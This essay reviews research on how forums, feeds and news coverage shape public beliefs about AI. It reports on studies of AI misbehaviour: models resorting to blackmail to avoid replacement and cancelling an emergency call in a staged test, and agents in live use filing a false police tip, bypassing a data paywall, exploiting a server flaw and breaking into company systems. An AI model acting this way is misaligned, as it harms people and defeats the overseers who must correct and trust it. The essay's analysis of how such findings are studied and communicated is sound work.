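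The wording made little difference. Hou and colleagues compared 13 outcomes, including who is responsible when AI causes harm and whether AI will match human doctors. With both technologies combined, the evidence favored no meaningful effect on 12 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other, whether AI will be as good as human teachers. The researchers note that an effect could still build up over months of reading, or be too small for their sample to detect.

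Describing AI as a different kind of thing does seem to change what people believe about it. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 470 Americans without specialized knowledge of AI watched either no video or a video under five minutes long that presented language models as machines, as tools or as companions. Everyone then rated on a seven-point scale how much they thought language models had each of 40 mental capacities.

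| Capacities | After the companion video | All other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, such as reasoning or remembering | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, such as having intentions or being self-aware | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological, such as feeling tired | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video increased the first two ratings by about half a point each. The effect remained when the researchers left out five capacities the video mentioned, so viewers weren't only repeating what they had heard. Even after the video, they mostly didn't believe that AI has emotions.

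These findings are compatible with Hou and colleagues' because the two teams tested different things. Hou and colleagues varied only the wording, while Chen and colleagues' companion video made different claims about what language models are. A post's claims about AI probably matter more than whether it uses a word like "thinks".

Nine months later, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new people and again found that the companion video raised ratings. The new participants also answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot called Theta. The video they had watched hardly affected how much they relied on Theta, since people in every group gave the same answer as the chatbot about three-quarters of the time. The only clear difference was that when Theta contradicted itself, people who had seen the machine video agreed with it 57% of the time, compared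 with 62% for participants as a whole.

Using the chatbot also seemed to weaken the video's effect. Among people who had watched the companion video, those who answered the questions before rating AI gave its cognitive abilities 5.41 out of seven, compared with 5.83 for those who rated AI first. However, the researchers had designed the chatbot, Theta, so that half its answers were wrong and half contradicted themselves, and an excellent chatbot might have had the opposite effect.

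Beliefs also changed between the two experiments. Across all groups, the average rating for the five cognitive abilities included in both surveys fell from 5.58 in November 2024 to 5.22 in August 2025, a drop about two-thirds as large as the companion video's effect on cognitive ratings in the first experiment. Models improved during those months, so the drop wasn't a response to AI getting worse. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have become more familiar with the technology, but the two groups of participants may also have differed.

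### What happens when readers see a score

The experiments described so far varied what people read or watched. Forum users also see each claim's score and ranking, along with replies that agree or object. Users can skip anything that bores them, whereas Hou and colleagues excluded anyone who got more than two of nine comprehension questions wrong. Shi and DiFranzo have proposed an experiment with realistic threads but haven't reported results. The random-vote experiments measured votes, not beliefs.

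The closest evidence on scores comes from Fakey, a news game that imitates a social media feed. In *Exposure to social engagement metrics increases vulnerability to misinformation*, Avram, Micallef and colleagues (2020) analyzed how about 8,600 people played it. Players saw real articles, half of them from sources with a poor reputation, and could share, like, fact-check or skip each one. The game showed a random number of likes and shares under each article, from zero to a million.

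The larger the number, the more often players liked or shared articles from unreliable sources, and the less often they fact-checked them. Because the number was random, the quality of the articles can't explain this. The pattern also held for mainstream news, though less consistently.

Avram and colleagues reported correlations of 0.97 for liking and sharing and −0.97 for fact-checking. They sorted the articles into a few groups by the engagement count shown and calculated these correlations from each group's average. The correlations therefore show that the rates rose or fell steadily from group to group, but not that the change was large. Overall, players fact-checked unreliable articles more often than they liked or shared them.

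Under the game's instructions, liking an article meant endorsing it and fact-checking it meant not trusting it. Players' choices are therefore some evidence of what they believed, but players were not asked whether they believed the articles, and they were also trying to win points. A player who saw 500,000 likes may have treated the number as a clue to the right answer.

This finding probably applies in part to posts about AI. A high score could make readers less likely to check a claim about a new model, especially if they can't judge it themselves. But the numbers in the game were often far larger than typical forum scores. The game also had no comments, which on a forum may explain what is wrong with a post.

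### What happens when researchers reorder a feed

Experiments that change people's real feeds are more realistic, but the ones that measured attitudes were about politics. Most tracked affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than toward the other. Researchers often have people rate each party from 0 to 100 degrees, then subtract one rating from the other.

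One of the longest experiments is *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), which studied 9,386 Americans who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension changed the feeds of five groups, using a different algorithm for each, and left a control group's feeds alone. Two algorithms moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and one of those also moved down insults and outrage. Another two replaced political posts with ones that either challenged stereotypes about the parties or were likely to interest both sides. The fifth added news from credible sources.

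| Experiment | Change to the feed | Effect on affective polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with Meta | Facebook and Instagram: feeds in order of time, no reshared posts, or fewer like-minded sources | None found |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X: posts likely to increase polarization moved down for ten days | Fell 2.1 degrees |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X: switched between the algorithmic and chronological feeds | None found |
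| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, X and Reddit: five new algorithms over about six months | Fell 1.5 degrees |

Stray and colleagues point out that polarization in the United States has grown by an average of 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades, so their algorithms undid about two and a half years of growth. But the effect on their full index of polarization was tiny, a drop of 0.027 standard deviations. If the index is normally distributed, a random person with a changed feed would be less polarized than a random person in the control group about 50.8% of the time, compared with 50% if the algorithms did nothing.

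Stray and colleagues found no effect on how much people knew about the news when they combined the results for all five algorithms. This may be the most important result for AI, because beliefs about what AI can do are closer to knowledge of the news than to dislike of a party. However, only one of the algorithms was meant to improve that knowledge, so the combined result could hide a small gain in that group.

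The experiment may also understate what a platform could do. The extension worked only on computers, so participants still saw their normal feeds on their phones. If a platform changed its ranking for everyone, people might also write different posts to suit the new ranking. On the other hand, only 3,739 people answered the final survey, and 62% of the sample were Democrats or leaned Democratic.

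Feeds have a clearer effect on what people see than on what they think. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) notes that the Facebook and Instagram trials strongly affected the political content people saw and interacted with, but Stray and colleagues describe the trials' effects on attitudes as null. In the paper's own controlled experiment, a ranking that rewarded engagement and personalized the results led people to more extreme material. People may come to agree with the extreme posts they read, but they may also read them out of curiosity or anger.

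The effects could be larger or smaller for AI. Many Americans have supported the same party for decades, but fewer have firm views about AI, so views about AI should be easier to change. The Harvard results support this, since the people who knew least about the arguments changed their views most. But AI is a small part of most people's feeds, so reordering a whole feed would only slightly change how much they read about it. Liberals and conservatives have also started to disagree about AI's dangers, and their views may become as hard to change as other partisan views.

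### How large the effects are and how long they last

The studies used different questions and scales, so their results are hard to compare directly. Dividing each change by the length of its scale gives a rough comparison.

| Study | What people read, watched or used | What changed | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | Seven or eight pages of warnings | Lower opinion of AI's effect on society, relative to readers of neutral packets | 11–13% |
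| Chen and colleagues, first experiment | A video of under five minutes | Higher ratings of AI's cognitive abilities | 9% |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Five headlines with introductions | AI seen as more capable of causing a catastrophe | 3–7% |
| Kestin and Soares | A one-hour event, without a control group | Higher estimate of existential risk | 6% |
| Stray and colleagues | Changed feeds over about six months | Less dislike of the other party | 1.5% |

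A few minutes or an hour with material about AI therefore moved the average answer by roughly 3% to 13% of the scale. Averages like these can come from a few people changing a lot, as at Harvard, where most people didn't change their estimates. A forum post probably has a smaller effect, because it is usually shorter than any of this material and a reader may give it only a few seconds.

Nobody knows how long the effects last. In all the studies of AI beliefs described here, people answered the final questions soon after reading, watching or listening. If the changes disappear within days, a single frightening thread hardly matters. But forum users may read dozens of such threads in a month, and this repetition could maintain or strengthen a belief. In the Harvard survey, people who already knew the arguments well changed less, which may mean that later exposures add less than early ones,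 but the survey didn't follow anyone over time. The best evidence on long exposure comes from Stray and colleagues' study, which altered people's feeds for six months and produced the smallest change in the table.

Warnings made people more worried about AI, but neutral explanations may do the reverse. In Hou and colleagues' experiment, people who read any of the four neutral packets became slightly more positive about AI's effect on society, although these changes were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Chen and colleagues found that people who had watched the machine video felt better about language models than people who had watched nothing, by half a point out of seven. Two forums that discuss AI equally often could therefore push their readers in opposite directions.

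The evidence is much better for beliefs about AI's dangers than for beliefs about its capabilities. Three randomized experiments with different texts suggest that reading about AI's dangers makes people more concerned, at least briefly. For capabilities, the clearest result is that a video about AI companions led people to think AI has more of a mind. The warnings in Hou and colleagues' experiment did not have a similar effect on what people expected AI to do. On six questions about whether AI will match, replace or be preferable to people, an average of 20% of answers favored AI both before and after reading, though some questions were about preferences rather than ability.

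None of these experiments tested the claims about AI's capabilities that people argue over most on forums. Researchers did not show participants a claim that AI progress had stalled, a screenshot of a chatbot failing at something easy, or a new model's test scores, and then ask what they thought AI could do. Researchers could easily test the effect of screenshots and test scores, for example by showing people a high or low score and asking them again a month later. Without such an experiment, there is no direct evidence that forum posts have made the public underestimate or overestimate AI.

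## How do safety findings fare in online discussion, and what helps?

Most people who hear about AI safety research never read the paper. They see a headline, or the thread under it, after several people have already shortened the finding. Anthropic's 2025 study of blackmail by AI models shows what this shortening can leave out.

### From a staged test to "96% of scenarios"

The first version came out in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Researchers gave the model access to the emails of a fictional company. The emails implied that the company was about to replace the model and that the engineer responsible was having an affair, and the model often threatened to expose the affair. Nolan (2025) called this a "fictional test" at the top of a Fortune story. Axios left the test out of its headline, *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025), so a reader could think the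 model had tried to blackmail real people.

In June Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a larger study of 16 models from several companies. The title refers to AI agents acting against what people intend. The main scenario again involved an affair and a planned replacement. The researchers deliberately closed off every harmless way for the model to reach its goal, so it had to fail or do harm. Willison reproduced the company's main chart, which covers five of the models, in a piece also titled *Agentic Misalignment*. Particle.news' *Anthropic’s Study Finds Most Leading AI Models Will Resort to Blackmail* gave much lower blackmail rates for three others, which the researchers tested with adapted versions of the scenario.

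| Model | Blackmail rate | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | Main |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | Main |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | Main |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | Main |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | Main |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 12% | Adapted |
| OpenAI o3 | 9% | Adapted |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 1% | Adapted |

Each rate on the chart comes from 100 runs of the same scenario. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96 of its runs, but the 96% isn't an estimate of how often the model blackmails people at work. Anthropic wrote that it knew of no such case in real use, and that current models preferred ethical methods when these were available.

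Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, explained most of this and quoted the researchers' admission that they had forced "binary choices between failure and harm". But the headline gave only the highest rate and did not mention that the scenario was fictional or that the models lacked alternatives. The article also called DeepSeek-R1's 79% the lowest rate, when it was only the lowest of the five on the chart.

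The finding changed more as others retold it. WMAL's *Study* (2025), a radio station's summary of the Fortune story, claimed in its headline that popular models would blackmail humans "in Up to 96% of Scenarios". The Jerusalem Post later wrote of misconduct in "as many as 96% of tested scenarios". A reader would think researchers had found blackmail in nearly all of a hundred different situations, when they had tried one situation a hundred times. Harvey (2025), in *Anthropic Says All AI Models Will Resort to Blackmail if Need Be*, turned a statement about all developers into one about all models. Anthropic had written that models from all developers did something harmful "in at least some cases", which is true if each developer has one such model.

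WMAL's article mentioned that the researchers had left the models few options. Conditions like this tended to appear in the articles but not in their headlines. That is a problem on forums, where people usually see only the headline before deciding whether to click.

### Alarm, "programmed" and "PR"

In a Hacker News thread about the study *Agentic Misalignment*, some users were alarmed, some thought the models had only done what researchers set them up to do, and some thought the study was marketing.

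In the most alarming scenario, a model could let someone die. An executive who plans to replace the model is trapped in a server room with too little oxygen, and the model can cancel the automatic call to emergency services. Seven of the ten models on Anthropic's chart canceled the call in more than half of their runs, though Claude Sonnet 3.7 never did. One user, who had been admiring a new product that gives an AI agent full control of a server, wrote, "The model chose to kill the executive? Are we really here?" The researchers, who had told the models to promote American interests, called the setup "extremely contrived".

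The alarmed users were right that safety training can fail under pressure, which Anthropic also concluded, but the study gives no reason to expect an office assistant to commit murder. One user pointed out that engineers run stress tests to make things fail, and that a test without failures would be suspicious. Another raised the more useful worry that if a few emails about conflicting goals can lead to blackmail, agents may also be telling many smaller lies that nobody notices. The study didn't measure small lies, but they would be much easier to find in ordinary use.

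The second group argued that a program with a goal and some tools just does what it is "programmed" to do, or dismissed the research as role play with chatbots. They had a point, since the researchers chose the goal, the threat and the options. Anthropic itself gave the best version of this objection, noting that the prompts put the affair and the replacement next to each other, which may have created a "Chekhov's gun" effect, named after the playwright's rule that a gun on stage must go off. A model that has learned from many stories may use the affair just because the prompt mentions it.

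The researchers didn't ask for blackmail, and according to The Jerusalem Post, models from other companies frequently disobeyed explicit instructions. As a control in the server-room test, the researchers excluded any model that canceled the call more than 1% of the time when it had no reason to want the executive dead, so the remaining models weren't just using every tool they had. Claude Opus 4 also blackmailed far more often when its written reasoning described the situation as real. This is evidence against the idea that it behaved badly only because it recognized a game, although a model's written reasoning isn't a reliable record of how it reached a decision. One user replied, "It's role play until it's not," since companies want to connect these models to real email.

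The third group distrusted the source. One user wrote that evidence of danger "conveniently implies" that a model is powerful without the company having to prove it. This usual marketing argument fits the study poorly, because Anthropic's own model had the highest rate on the chart. The same user's suspicion of cherry-picking is fairer, since the company chose the scenarios and the five models on its main chart. Anthropic released the code, so skeptics could have changed the scenario and run it themselves, but nobody in the thread mentioned doing so. Another user accused the company of hiding that Claude had faced a choice between two options, but Anthropic had explained the forced choice in the study.

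One commenter had wondered whether the models were imitating how people in their training text behave when threatened. Anthropic later reached a similar view. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company blamed internet text that portrays AI as evil and eager to preserve itself, and it considers the problem fixed in newer models. Claude Haiku 4.5 got a perfect score on the blackmail test. The 96% figure is therefore out of date for today's Claude, though a company's success on its own test doesn't rule out other kinds of misbehavior.

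### When the events were real

Claude Haiku 4.5 also sent a false murder tip to the police, which Anthropic disclosed in its October 2026 report on unintended actions. The report describes four kinds of behavior: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, getting around restrictions on data, and using link shorteners to evade a limit on web addresses.

On July 18 the model was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages. It reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in the tip form. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quoted the false tip, in which the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene. The tip went to spam and never reached investigators. Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on September 28, and told the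 police on October 7. The police called the 81-day delay "unacceptable".

News coverage focused on the fake murder tip, which was the most vivid incident but not the clearest case of a model ignoring limits. Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't rule out submitting forms. Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026) also described a state agency that charged a fee for public data. Claude Mythos 5 found that the agency's public dashboard gave every visitor an access token, requested one and took the data without paying. In another case, a model found a flaw in a university's server and used it to run commands. Unclear instructions partly excuse submitting a form, but not inventing a witness, and they explain the other two cases much less well.

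In their 2025 blackmail study, Anthropic's researchers asked what agents would do when they met obstacles to their goals. The October workarounds in the report are one example from live websites of what agents do. Anthropic calls this behavior "persistence," according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). But the workarounds don't show that models blackmail people outside a test.

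Safety findings can meet disbelief even when they describe real incidents, and the clearest forum evidence of this concerns some earlier ones. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during security tests. Constellation Research's headline for *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* included the question "Real worry or marketing?" In a Hacker News thread that simonw started, one user called the affair an "attention-seeking stunt" and another compared the company to the boy who cried wolf. A third replied that Anthropic couldn't win, because these users would condemn it whether it published or stayed silent. That user added that a company trying to boast wouldn't have called the attacks unsophisticated.

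The skeptics in this exchange mostly questioned Anthropic's motives, whereas in 2025 many questioned whether the behavior meant anything. That may be progress, but a few comments from two threads can't establish a trend. A proper comparison would describe the same action to randomly chosen readers as either a test or a real event, and vary whether the news came from the company or the victim. The Philadelphia case suggests that the source could matter, because police found the submission in their own records and nobody has to take Anthropic's word that it happened.

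Real incidents need context too. Anthropic found the three break-ins by reviewing 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, or about one incident in 47,000 runs. That rate comes from searching many runs for rare failures, while the 96%, which also describes Claude, comes from a scenario built to produce failures. Someone could quote the 96% to frighten people or the one in 47,000 to reassure them.

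### Showing what AI can do first

Campaigners and researchers disagree about how to present such findings. The LessWrong member who worried that the public would deny AI's capabilities recommended talking more about what AI can do and less about extinction, because warnings of extinction sound absurd to someone who thinks AI can't sort email. In the same discussion, a volunteer for a group that wants to pause AI development reported that the most common objection from students and people on the street was that AI won't be very powerful, and the second most common was that nobody can do anything about it.

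Test scores may not help much. The volunteer expected many people to respond that of course a computer can do math. Another member had sometimes changed friends' minds by letting them use a good coding agent, but also found that people who come to believe in powerful AI often want to build it without thinking through the consequences. Others noted that critics hear any praise of AI's abilities as advertising.

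All of this evidence is anecdotal, and the people who collected it already believed in the danger. The strategy makes sense for capability skeptics because it directly addresses their objection, but it is less useful with people who already think AI is powerful and expect it to turn out well.

### Starting with jobs and children

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence for leading with personal harms. Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk, and the paper's stated aim is to get the public to demand regulation. On October 20 and 21, 2025, the team surveyed 1,063 Americans from online panels and weighted the answers by age, sex, region, education and 2024 presidential vote.

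The researchers wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four messages chosen at random, so they saw each message about three times on average. In each question, they picked the message most likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative, and the one least likely to. This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating every message as very important.

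| Theme | Result |
|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest average |
| Children | Also high, and the most consistent across its three messages |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest |
| Inequality | More often chosen as least persuasive |
| Mental health | Same, mainly because of one message; average of zero without it |
| Existential risk | Lowest average |

A score of zero means that people chose a message as most persuasive about as often as they chose it as least persuasive. Trippenbach and colleagues found that existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. These results are less uniform than their abstract suggests, which calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics".

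The test indicates which of these 18 messages people prefer, but it has three important limits. The scores are relative, so one theme had to come last even if every message would have moved people to act. Nobody signed a petition, and the study had no control group. In the team's focus groups, people rarely connected the threat to their own jobs with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. People might therefore agree with the winning theme but not write to Congress.

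Third, three messages are a small sample of what could be said about extinction. A single message about an AI therapist lowered the overall result for the mental health theme, and one badly chosen message about extinction could have had the same effect on its theme. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about existential risk, although both describe threats to enormous numbers of people, so the problem may be abstract warnings rather than the subject of catastrophe.

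Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to care about dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They say they haven't tested these explanations for AI. They also note that searches for "AI extinction" stayed low after the 2023 statement on extinction, while news of a teenager's suicide in August 2025 led to a large rise in searches for "AI suicide". Search data can show what people are curious about at a given moment, but are poor evidence of what would get them to act.

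### Saying it plainly

Other campaigners prefer to state the catastrophic risk directly. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that this raises concern about catastrophe without clearly reducing concern about present harms. But the experiments measured concern, whereas Trippenbach and colleagues asked what would make people act. The risk of extinction could worry people without moving them to sign a petition, perhaps because a signature seems useless against it.

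Trippenbach and colleagues concede that a campaign about chatbots and children may win age limits and then lose momentum. They hope that testing requirements, audits and liability rules introduced for everyday harms will later help against larger ones. A LessWrong commenter was less optimistic and argued that people who see a near-term harm as the real problem will look for a fix to it and let development continue. On this view, campaigners who want to slow AI development need to explain their main reason at some point.

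Researcher Jacob Coxon spoke plainly when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety, which organized the 2023 statement, reported in its newsletter *AISN #81* that public attention to AI risk surged. The newsletter also covered Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Hubinger put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, but considered current models low-risk. His answer is a good model for researchers because it separates future danger from present danger.

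Readers can't easily dismiss a resignation as marketing for the company that the person is criticizing. But they can't check a resignation the way they can check code, so its value as evidence depends on what the person knew. The surge in attention had several possible causes. Fortune reported that OpenAI disclosed six cases of "unexpected or concerning" model behavior that month, and ABC News described a White House meeting with technology leaders, who were giving dire warnings of their own. Even if Coxon caused most of the surge, many people may have followed the story without changing their minds.

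The three strategies suit different readers. A person who thinks AI is useless needs to see what it can do, and a worried parent may want to hear about chatbots. Nobody appears to have compared the strategies on the same people and checked weeks later what they believed or did.

### What researchers can do

Researchers have more control over how they write up a finding than over which message prevails on a forum. Five habits seem worth adopting, though the evidence that they work is uneven.

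| Measure | Best available support | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Put the conditions in the first sentence | Articles about the blackmail study kept conditions that headlines lost | Suggestive, from a few cases |
| Link the evidence and steps to reproduce it | Outsiders can test objections instead of arguing about motives | Strong for checking, unknown for persuasion |
| Reply early | Quick Community Notes were associated with fewer reposts | Moderate, but not from researchers' replies |
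| Disclose interests | Readers raised motives in both the staged and the real cases | Weak, and it could lower trust |
| State uncertainty | Anthropic's caveats anticipated several objections | Weak |

A first sentence that states the test conditions might read, "In a fictional company where we had removed every harmless way to succeed, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96 of 100 runs." It is longer than "AI blackmails engineers", but anyone who copies it alone will still pass on the essentials. Charts need the same care because people share them as screenshots. Anthropic titled its main chart "Simulated Blackmail Rates Across Models", which at least kept the word "simulated" with the numbers.

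Links help most when they lead to evidence that critics can check. After disclosing the break-ins, Anthropic released a transcript of one of them. Its researchers had also edited the transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, and Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. This directly answers the claim that the model thought it was playing a game, and outsiders can examine the evidence. The October report is harder to check because Anthropic withheld most of the organizations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing flaws in their systems. Researchers who have good reasons like these for withholding details should state them. Few readers will run code or read a transcript, but one who does, as Willison did with the blackmail scenarios, can explain the findings to thousands of others.

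An early reply to the claim that Anthropic hid the forced choice could have corrected it before other readers believed it. Thomas Bloom's quick correction about the Erdős problems shows how well this can work when the person replying knows the subject best. Correcting a claim is harder for a company's employee, because users may treat the reply as more publicity. Researchers should therefore say in the reply itself who employs them, and concede the points that critics have right.

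### The risk of trying too hard to persuade

A stronger objection to choosing messages by how well they work is that researchers may win attention for one finding and lose trust in the next. The Hacker News user who mentioned the boy who cried wolf was discussing break-ins that had really happened, but thought Anthropic had "played this game for years" and saw no reason to believe it now.

Trippenbach and colleagues give this objection some support. They recommend vivid stories of present-day harm "regardless of how common they may be", and say these stories work because people judge how common something is by how easily they can recall an example. By that reasoning, a campaign built on these stories could leave people believing that the harms are more common than they are. A campaigner may accept that for the sake of regulation, but accepting it conflicts with a scientist's job of telling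 people how large a risk is.

Researchers can choose which true finding to mention first without being dishonest, and a paper that nobody understands doesn't inform anyone. But the choice becomes a problem when readers would feel misled if they saw the rest of the evidence. Researchers can check for this before publishing by asking a few people outside the field to estimate how common or likely the harm is, first after reading only the headline and first paragraph, and again after reading the full results. If the estimates fall sharply, the opening needs rewriting, even if it would have received the most upvotes.

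## What does forum opinion do to democratic oversight of AI?

Elected officials can carry out the public's wishes about AI only if they know what those wishes are, and online posts are a quick and cheap place to look. Some people think relying on these posts damages democratic oversight, meaning voters' control over AI through elections, legislatures and local councils. Others think online communities give officials information they wouldn't otherwise get and bring in people officials would otherwise ignore.

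### The case that forums distort oversight

The investor Mark Cuban made a version of this complaint on X in September 2026. According to TechSpot's *Mark Cuban says social media-fueled AI backlash poses a bigger threat* (2026), he wrote that algorithms were "amplifying the anti AI sentiment far beyond any positive AI sentiment". He considered people's response to social media a far greater risk than swarms of AI agents. He also found it ironic that Meta and Google would earn money from anti-AI posts and spend it on building AI.

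Forum opinion can damage democratic oversight of AI only if officials or journalists treat it as public opinion, it differs from what the public thinks, and policy follows it.

Officials judge opinion partly by who speaks up. Fortune (2026) reported that a mayor named Higdon said emails, texts and calls about a proposed data center ran "999 to one against", and that anyone who voted for it would have lost office. Those messages were private, but people who contact a mayor are as self-selected as people who post on Reddit.

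Michael Whitesides, a spokesperson for Local Progress, a nonprofit that works with local elected officials, told 404 Media that Facebook content farms had begun making AI-generated images against data centers. He said this showed "how universal and uncontroversial this opposition is". Content farms make whatever gets a reaction, so their choices are weak evidence of how people would vote. Whitesides also had better evidence, since local officials in both conservative and liberal areas had reported the same opposition.

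These are anecdotes, as are the news stories that treated Hacker News or Reddit as a guide to the public. Researchers could learn more by asking legislators and reporters how much public support they think an AI policy has and what they base that on, then comparing their estimates with a good poll.

Online opinion is skewed, but not always in the direction Cuban assumes. In the AI subreddits that Drexel University researchers studied, trust slightly exceeded distrust, while in most representative polls more Americans feel negative about AI than positive. An official who relied on those subreddits would think the public liked AI more than it does. Negative posts score higher on Hacker News, which fits Cuban's complaint, but TechSpot quotes no figures from him. To test his claim, researchers would need to compare the anti-AI share of the posts people write with the anti-AI share of the posts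 the algorithms show.

The evidence that policy follows online opinion is weakest at the national level. About half of Americans have been more concerned than excited about AI since 2023, and Congress still hasn't passed a major law on the most advanced models. President Trump has called fears of an AI catastrophe a "hoax". Local officials are probably more responsive, because a few hundred angry residents can decide a small-town election.

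Cuban's worry about how people react has at least one serious example. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, OpenAI's Chris Lehane blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reported that an account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The idea may therefore not have come from social media. Campaigners have good reason to choose their words carefully, but one attack can't show that angry people are a greater danger than AI agents.

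### The case that forums help

Zhu and colleagues cite research describing online communities as "early-warning sensors" that document problems well before developers or regulators acknowledge them. They didn't test this claim, but about 39% of the posts in their table of themes concerned difficulties with self-regulation, such as dependence on a chatbot, relapse and attempts to cope. A company could easily miss such problems in technical tests because they develop over weeks or months in someone's private life.

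Forum warnings work only for harms that users can see. A Hacker News commenter quickly recognized that posts on Moltbook might hijack the agents reading them, but no forum user could have known about Claude's false murder tip, which sat in a police spam folder until Anthropic found it. Forums also raise false alarms, as with the faked Moltbook screenshots. To judge how useful the warnings are, researchers would have to find the first posts about harms that regulators later confirmed and also count the similar complaints that were never confirmed.

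The second part of the argument is that forums give a voice to people whom formal processes leave out. In *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) cite work arguing that company executives and unelected officials make many of the important decisions about AI without involving the public. They compared the views of 330 Americans, chosen to match the population in age, sex, ethnicity and political leaning, with those expressed in interviews by the 100 people on *Time*'s 2023 list of influential figures in AI.

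The public worried about losing control of AI and saw few benefits. The influential figures saw many benefits and emphasized regulation, which the researchers guess was partly a way to deflect attention from making money. The comparison is rough because *Time* had asked each figure about their own achievements, while the researchers asked the public directly for hopes and fears. A figure who didn't mention a fear to *Time* may still have had it.

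Official decisions exclude people, which is a good argument for more public participation, but forums can exclude people too. Reddit's American users are disproportionately young and college-educated, so officials who listened only to them would replace one unrepresentative group with another.

Forum users can challenge what companies say about their products. Thomas Bloom quickly and publicly corrected OpenAI's claim about the Erdős problems, and the correction worked. A legislator who had seen only the original post would have been misled about what GPT-5 could do.

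### How opposition to data centers reached the ballot

AI companies need enormous data centers, which are buildings full of computers, to train and run their models. On November 3, 2026, opponents of data centers won 40 of 41 local votes, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), a list of results for the election site Ballotpedia.

| What voters did | Measures |
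|---|---|
| Approved a full ban | 5 |
| Approved a partial ban | 12 |
| Approved a six-month moratorium | 3 |
| Approved zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 |
| Approved a non-binding statement of opposition | 2 |
| Rejected a non-binding statement of support | 7 |
| Rejected rezoning or another step toward development | 6 |

The one exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters defeated a review requirement for certain developments. *How Data Center Organizers Do Their Work, and Where It Goes Next* (Totoni, Gustafson and Jackson, 2026) calls the 40 measures "moratoriums", but only three were, and nine had no legal force. Still, the result was lopsided, and voters had also favored limits in all six earlier local votes.

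Local Facebook groups opposing data centers grew quickly before the election. OK Energy Today's *Growing data center opposition* (2026) reported that two campaign organizations had found 268 such groups in April, with about 360,000 members. The organizations estimated that membership had quadrupled since December and that they had found at most 70% of the groups. By July, another tracker listed at least 430 groups with over 525,000 members, according to The New Lede's *The Kansas community fighting data centers before they arrive* (2026). The membership totals count people once for each group they join, and they don't show how many members live near a proposed site.

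Opponents also delayed or stopped at least 75 projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a count by the research firm Data Center Watch that Fortune (2026) reported, while the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833. But the firm looks for opposition partly on social media, according to one of its job advertisements that Tech Policy Press quoted, so some of the increase could reflect groups becoming easier to find.

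Totoni and colleagues' interviews with 25 participants give the best account of what online tools contributed. Organizers used Facebook and similar services to bring neighbors to public hearings, Signal to discuss strategy within a small core group, and shared drives to store public records. One participant said the organizers personally knew everyone in their group's Signal chat. Successful groups usually built trust in person first, then used technology to reach more people. The list of tools doesn't include Reddit or Hacker News, so the interviews are evidence about local groups more than about technology forums.

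Other reports fit that description. In Hermantown, Minnesota, residents found each other through social media before they learned to protest and knock on doors. In Citrus County, Florida, about 12 people came to the first meeting, but the organizers later had a following of roughly 7,000. The Miami Herald reported that a county commission candidate unbuttoned her blazer at an event there to reveal a "No Data Center!" T-shirt, which suggests she valued the group's support.

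People were angry about data centers because of local grievances, not because of social media. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) cites energy bills, land use and local control. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution and notes that Black environmental organizers had been fighting for years. *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (2026), by the consultancy Carbon Direct, found that opponents complained most consistently about secrecy, including nondisclosure agreements and closed-door negotiations.

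The online groups probably helped turn these grievances into signatures and turnout, but nobody appears to have measured by how much. Researchers could compare towns that faced similar proposals, some with an active Facebook group and some without, though a town with angrier residents is also more likely to have a group.

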